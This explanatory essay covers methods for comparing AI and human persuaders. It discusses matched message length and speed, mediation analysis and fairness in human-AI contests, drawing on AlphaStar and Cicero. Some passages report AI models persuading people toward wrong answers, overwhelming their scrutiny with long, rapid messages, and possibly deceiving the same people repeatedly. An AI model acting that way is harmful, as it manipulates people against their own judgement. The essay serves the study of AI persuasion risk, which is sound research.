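An AI's lead at one message length could be very different from its lead at another. A drug that works only in combination with aspirin will look useless if nobody takes aspirin. In the same way, an AI that is unusually good at organising a lot of material might show no lead at 50 words per message and a large one at 300. Pearl advises choosing the level to suit the policy being considered. Fifty words is a sensible level for studying a rule that would limit chatbots to the length of human messages, but there is no special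 reason to think it reveals an AI's true skill.

Pearl distinguishes this from the *natural* direct effect, in which each person keeps the level of the mediator they would have had without the treatment. A human debater might write 90 words to someone who asks a hard question and 20 to someone who seems bored. A natural comparison would hold the AI to the same length with each person. Nobody can run this comparison directly, because each persuadee would have to talk to a human and then have the same conversation with an AI as if for the first time. Matching average length is a practical substitute, but it doesn't ensure that the human and the AI write more to the same people.

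*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls a difference like the throughput term an "eliminated effect", the part of the total effect that disappears when researchers fix the mediator. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that if the treatment and the mediator interact, this difference can't be read as the part of AI's lead that works through throughput. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) makes a similar objection. Because the experiment randomly assigned people to the two versions, the 4.2 points are a sound estimate of how much the limits reduce the AI's effect, but they don't measure what a person would gain without those limits.

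An eliminated effect is meaningful only if fixing the mediator doesn't affect the outcome in some other way. An instruction to write 51 words might break this rule if it made the AI's prose unnaturally stiff, since part of the loss would then come from the stiffness rather than the length.

Eliminated effects may also be hard to replicate. The 2026 paper on conjoint experiments, which ask people to judge profiles such as those of political candidates, compared its results with those from two earlier samples. Ordinary effects correlated above 0.90 across the studies, but eliminated effects correlated at only 0.45 to 0.59. A difference between two estimates includes the errors of both, so the 4.2-point throughput term should be checked in another experiment.

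### Adjusting for length after the fact

It would be much easier to let everyone write as they like, record how much they wrote and adjust for it with a regression. Liu and colleagues did this with their quiz, in which Claude wrote about 622 more words per quiz than human persuaders. On its own, word count appeared to explain 6.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly eight, but the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 12.2. When they included four other features of the text, such as the frequency of words like "completely", the estimate for word count fell to 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9.

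So length might explain none of Claude's lead or more than all of it. A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody assigned the lengths at random. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out that this kind of analysis treats the mediator (here, length) as if it were random, which is much less plausible than assuming the same of the treatment.

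Suppose that length has no effect on persuasion. Half of the persuadees are curious, so they get 60-word replies and shift by 12 points. The other half are bored, so they get 20-word replies and shift by 4. A regression of shift on reply length would estimate an effect of 0.2 points per word. If an AI wrote 20 more words per reply than human persuaders did, an analyst using that estimate would wrongly attribute 4 points of its lead to length.

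The error can also go the other way. A stubborn persuadee may raise objection after objection, so the persuader writes more and still fails. Length would then look useless or harmful even if it helped.

Another problem is that AI and human messages barely overlap in length. Claude averaged 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that estimating a controlled direct effect at some level of the mediator, here message length, requires both groups to have a chance of reaching that level. If almost no human wrote 70 words, a regression can only estimate how such a human would have done by extrapolating from much shorter messages.

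The method can also produce a complicated explanation for a difference that may not exist. DeepSeek did about as well as people on the questions that both experiments used. The regression divided this near-tie into a gain of 3.2 points from five features of DeepSeek's text and a loss of 4.6 points from everything else. Both effects could be real, but Liu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

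Hackenburg and colleagues also put the number of claims and the number of words into the same regression, and claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This result supports their account of why AI wins, but it has the same weakness, because a curious listener can draw out more claims as well as more words.

Randomising length avoids both problems. If the software sets the length before the chat begins, the persuadee's curiosity can't affect it, and every length gets enough conversations to compare. The difference between the constrained and unconstrained AI is therefore stronger evidence than any of these regressions.

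### What the limits remove

The most obvious drawback of holding an AI to human limits is that the comparison can become less realistic. A political campaign that uses an AI agent in a chat window has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before answering a voter, so the unconstrained AI is the realistic one there. In some other settings, something closer to the constrained AI may be realistic. Few people would read a 294-word text message from a campaign, and in a phone call neither side can usefully speak much faster than about 150 words per minute.

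Word limits also rule out strategies that need volume. An AI with 300 words can answer an objection, explain the evidence and add two more reasons in case the first fails, but with 50 words it has to choose among these. The matched test is therefore a good measure of skill at choosing what to say, but a poor measure of skill at keeping a long explanation clear and relevant.

Some of these strategies may not be admirable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to examine the AI's claims and think of counterarguments. If so, the unconstrained AI persuades partly by overwhelming people, and an evaluation that used only short messages would miss this.

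The third loss is the model's usual way of writing. The length target came from the debaters' own messages, so they didn't have to change how they wrote, but the AI had to cut its messages from almost 300 words to about 50. The limit handicapped only the AI, much as requiring 300-word messages would handicap only the debaters.

The length limit may have made the AI look less skilled than it is. It was told to persuade by giving information, a strategy that had won in tests without a human-length limit. At 50 words per message, it might do better to ask a question first and then use the one fact that matters. The debaters had about seven hours of live practice at their own length, but the AI's strategy was not comparably tuned for short messages. A fairer matched test would try several prompts under the limit and then use the best one with new persuadees. If the AI gained two points from this,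 it would lead the coached debaters instead of tying with them.

The limits may also have helped the AI, because the constrained version seemed more human to people. That could matter in a game where players distrust anyone they suspect of being a program.

### Whether speed should count

People have argued about how to treat speed ever since AI programs began winning fast games. One side objects to presenting speed as intelligence. A motorbike can outrun any sprinter, but not because it has better running technique. On this view, if Cicero did well partly because it could hold six conversations at once, or AlphaStar partly because it could control many units at the same time, their developers should say so and not credit the whole result to better planning.

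The other side replies that an AI that manipulates better than people is dangerous however it gains that advantage. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer is harmed just as much if the scammer succeeded by typing quickly. People also spend more and more of their lives online, where an AI can use its full speed, so a contest that looks unfair in a laboratory may be a good model of real conditions.

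Both sides are right, because the objection is about what the system can do with each message and the reply is about what happens to people who encounter it. They conflict only when someone treats the system's win at full speed as proof of superior judgement, or its tie under limits as proof of safety.

It's harder to decide what to do about speed of thought. One reader of AI Impacts' article on AlphaStar argued that human players can press the buttons quickly enough but need time to work out which ones to press. Likewise, AlphaZero would beat a person at speed chess by finding good moves faster rather than by moving the pieces faster. On this view, fast thinking is a large part of skill, and slowing down an AI's actions leaves the real difference in place.

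For written persuasion, typing probably matters more. At 40 words per minute, 54 words take 81 of the debaters' 95 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds for reading and thinking. At 60 words per minute, typing takes 54 seconds and leaves 41. Dictation would remove much of the typing time, but debaters would still need as long to think. If debaters who dictated became nearly as persuasive as the unconstrained AI, typing speed would have been their main handicap.

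AlphaStar is a useful precedent because DeepMind limited its speed and tested it again. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, the new version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, with further limits over longer periods. The match was still imperfect because people waste many of their actions by repeating commands. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar still finished in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe. Its speed could no longer explain the result, although some people could still beat it. Similarly, the constrained AI persuader seems to beat ordinary people but only tie with coached elite debaters.

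### Why complete fairness is impossible

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a human and an AI can be completely fair unless the AI is essentially a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. They start from the observation that a contest seems unfair when one side benefits from something that shouldn't affect the game. There are two ways to remove such a benefit, and both become absurd if taken far enough.

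One way to match the two sides is to give the human the machine's resources. A chess player could get the program's opening tables, then extra boards for trying out moves, then software to calculate the moves, until the same program was choosing the moves for both sides. In a persuasion contest, a debater could get the AI's facts, then its outlines, then its finished replies. The experiment would then compare the AI with itself.

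The other is to take resources away from the machine. Critics could object to a chess program's stored openings, then to its ability to search ahead, then to its calculations. Since everything a program does is some kind of calculation, no victory would ever count. Similarly, an AI persuader without speed, length, memory, training or preparation could not persuade anyone.

Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss such contests. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often make later versions less dependent on fast reactions and human expertise, and better at similar problems. They also note that an ability that seems unfair in a game, such as taking many actions per minute, can be very desirable in practical use.

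A more modest standard comes from robot football, where Stone and colleagues wanted rules that preserve the essence of the game. For example, robots shouldn't run much faster than people or communicate in ways people can't hear. If the robots then won, most people would agree that they had won at football.

This standard works well for hidden-role games. Few people would call it Mafia if one player posted thousands of words in a two-and-a-half-minute discussion, because the others couldn't read and answer them in time, so a limit on volume preserves the game. Making the AI forget who voted for whom doesn't seem necessary, since a person with a notepad would still be playing Mafia. The standard is less helpful for political persuasion, which has no agreed rules to preserve.

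### Which comparison answers which question

Since no single contest is fair in every respect, researchers should choose the comparison that suits their question:

| Question | Comparison | Result with coached debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Would an AI with its usual throughput persuade people more than debaters do? | Fast AI and slow human | AI ahead by 4.1 pp |
| Does AI persuade better with a human's message length and speed? | Slow AI and slow human | 0.0 pp |
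| How much would those limits weaken AI? | Fast AI and slow AI | 4.2 pp |
| Does AI make better use of high throughput? | Fast AI and fast human | Not measured |

To estimate the risk from an AI in use, researchers should give it the speed and length that its operators would allow. They should let human campaigners work as they normally would, including pasting prepared answers if that is their usual practice. The number of contacts also matters. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about one point per question while theirs stayed level. At that rate, its lead would have been about four points by the tenth question. The decline came mainly from questions where it argued for a wrong answer, so a one-question test could exaggerate the threat from an AI that deceives the same people repeatedly.

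The matched gap is the best available evidence on manipulation skill, provided both sides have had a chance to prepare for the limits. It is also a better guide to settings that naturally restrict how much anyone can say. However, a tie in short text messages doesn't guarantee a tie on the phone, where tone of voice also matters.

To make forecasts, researchers need both constrained and unconstrained results from successive models. Reading time limits how much more an AI can gain from volume. At 240 words per minute, the unconstrained AI's 1,900 words take about eight minutes to read, over half of a typical 14-minute conversation, so people wouldn't have time to read ten times as much. Any large improvement in conversations of that length would therefore have to come from better use of the same amount of text, which the constrained test should help to detect. An AI that leads because of its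 speed may later keep that lead under stricter limits. AlphaStar was beating almost everyone under such limits less than a year after its disputed first victories.

Reporting results only with human limits, or only without them, can hide an important difference. For example, two models might each move attitudes by 14 points without those limits, but by 10 and 13 points with them. Testing only the unconstrained versions would make the models look equally persuasive, even though a rule on message length and speed would weaken the first much more than the second. Testing only the constrained versions would reveal that difference in skill, but not that a campaign could get the same 14 points from either model in an ordinary chat window.
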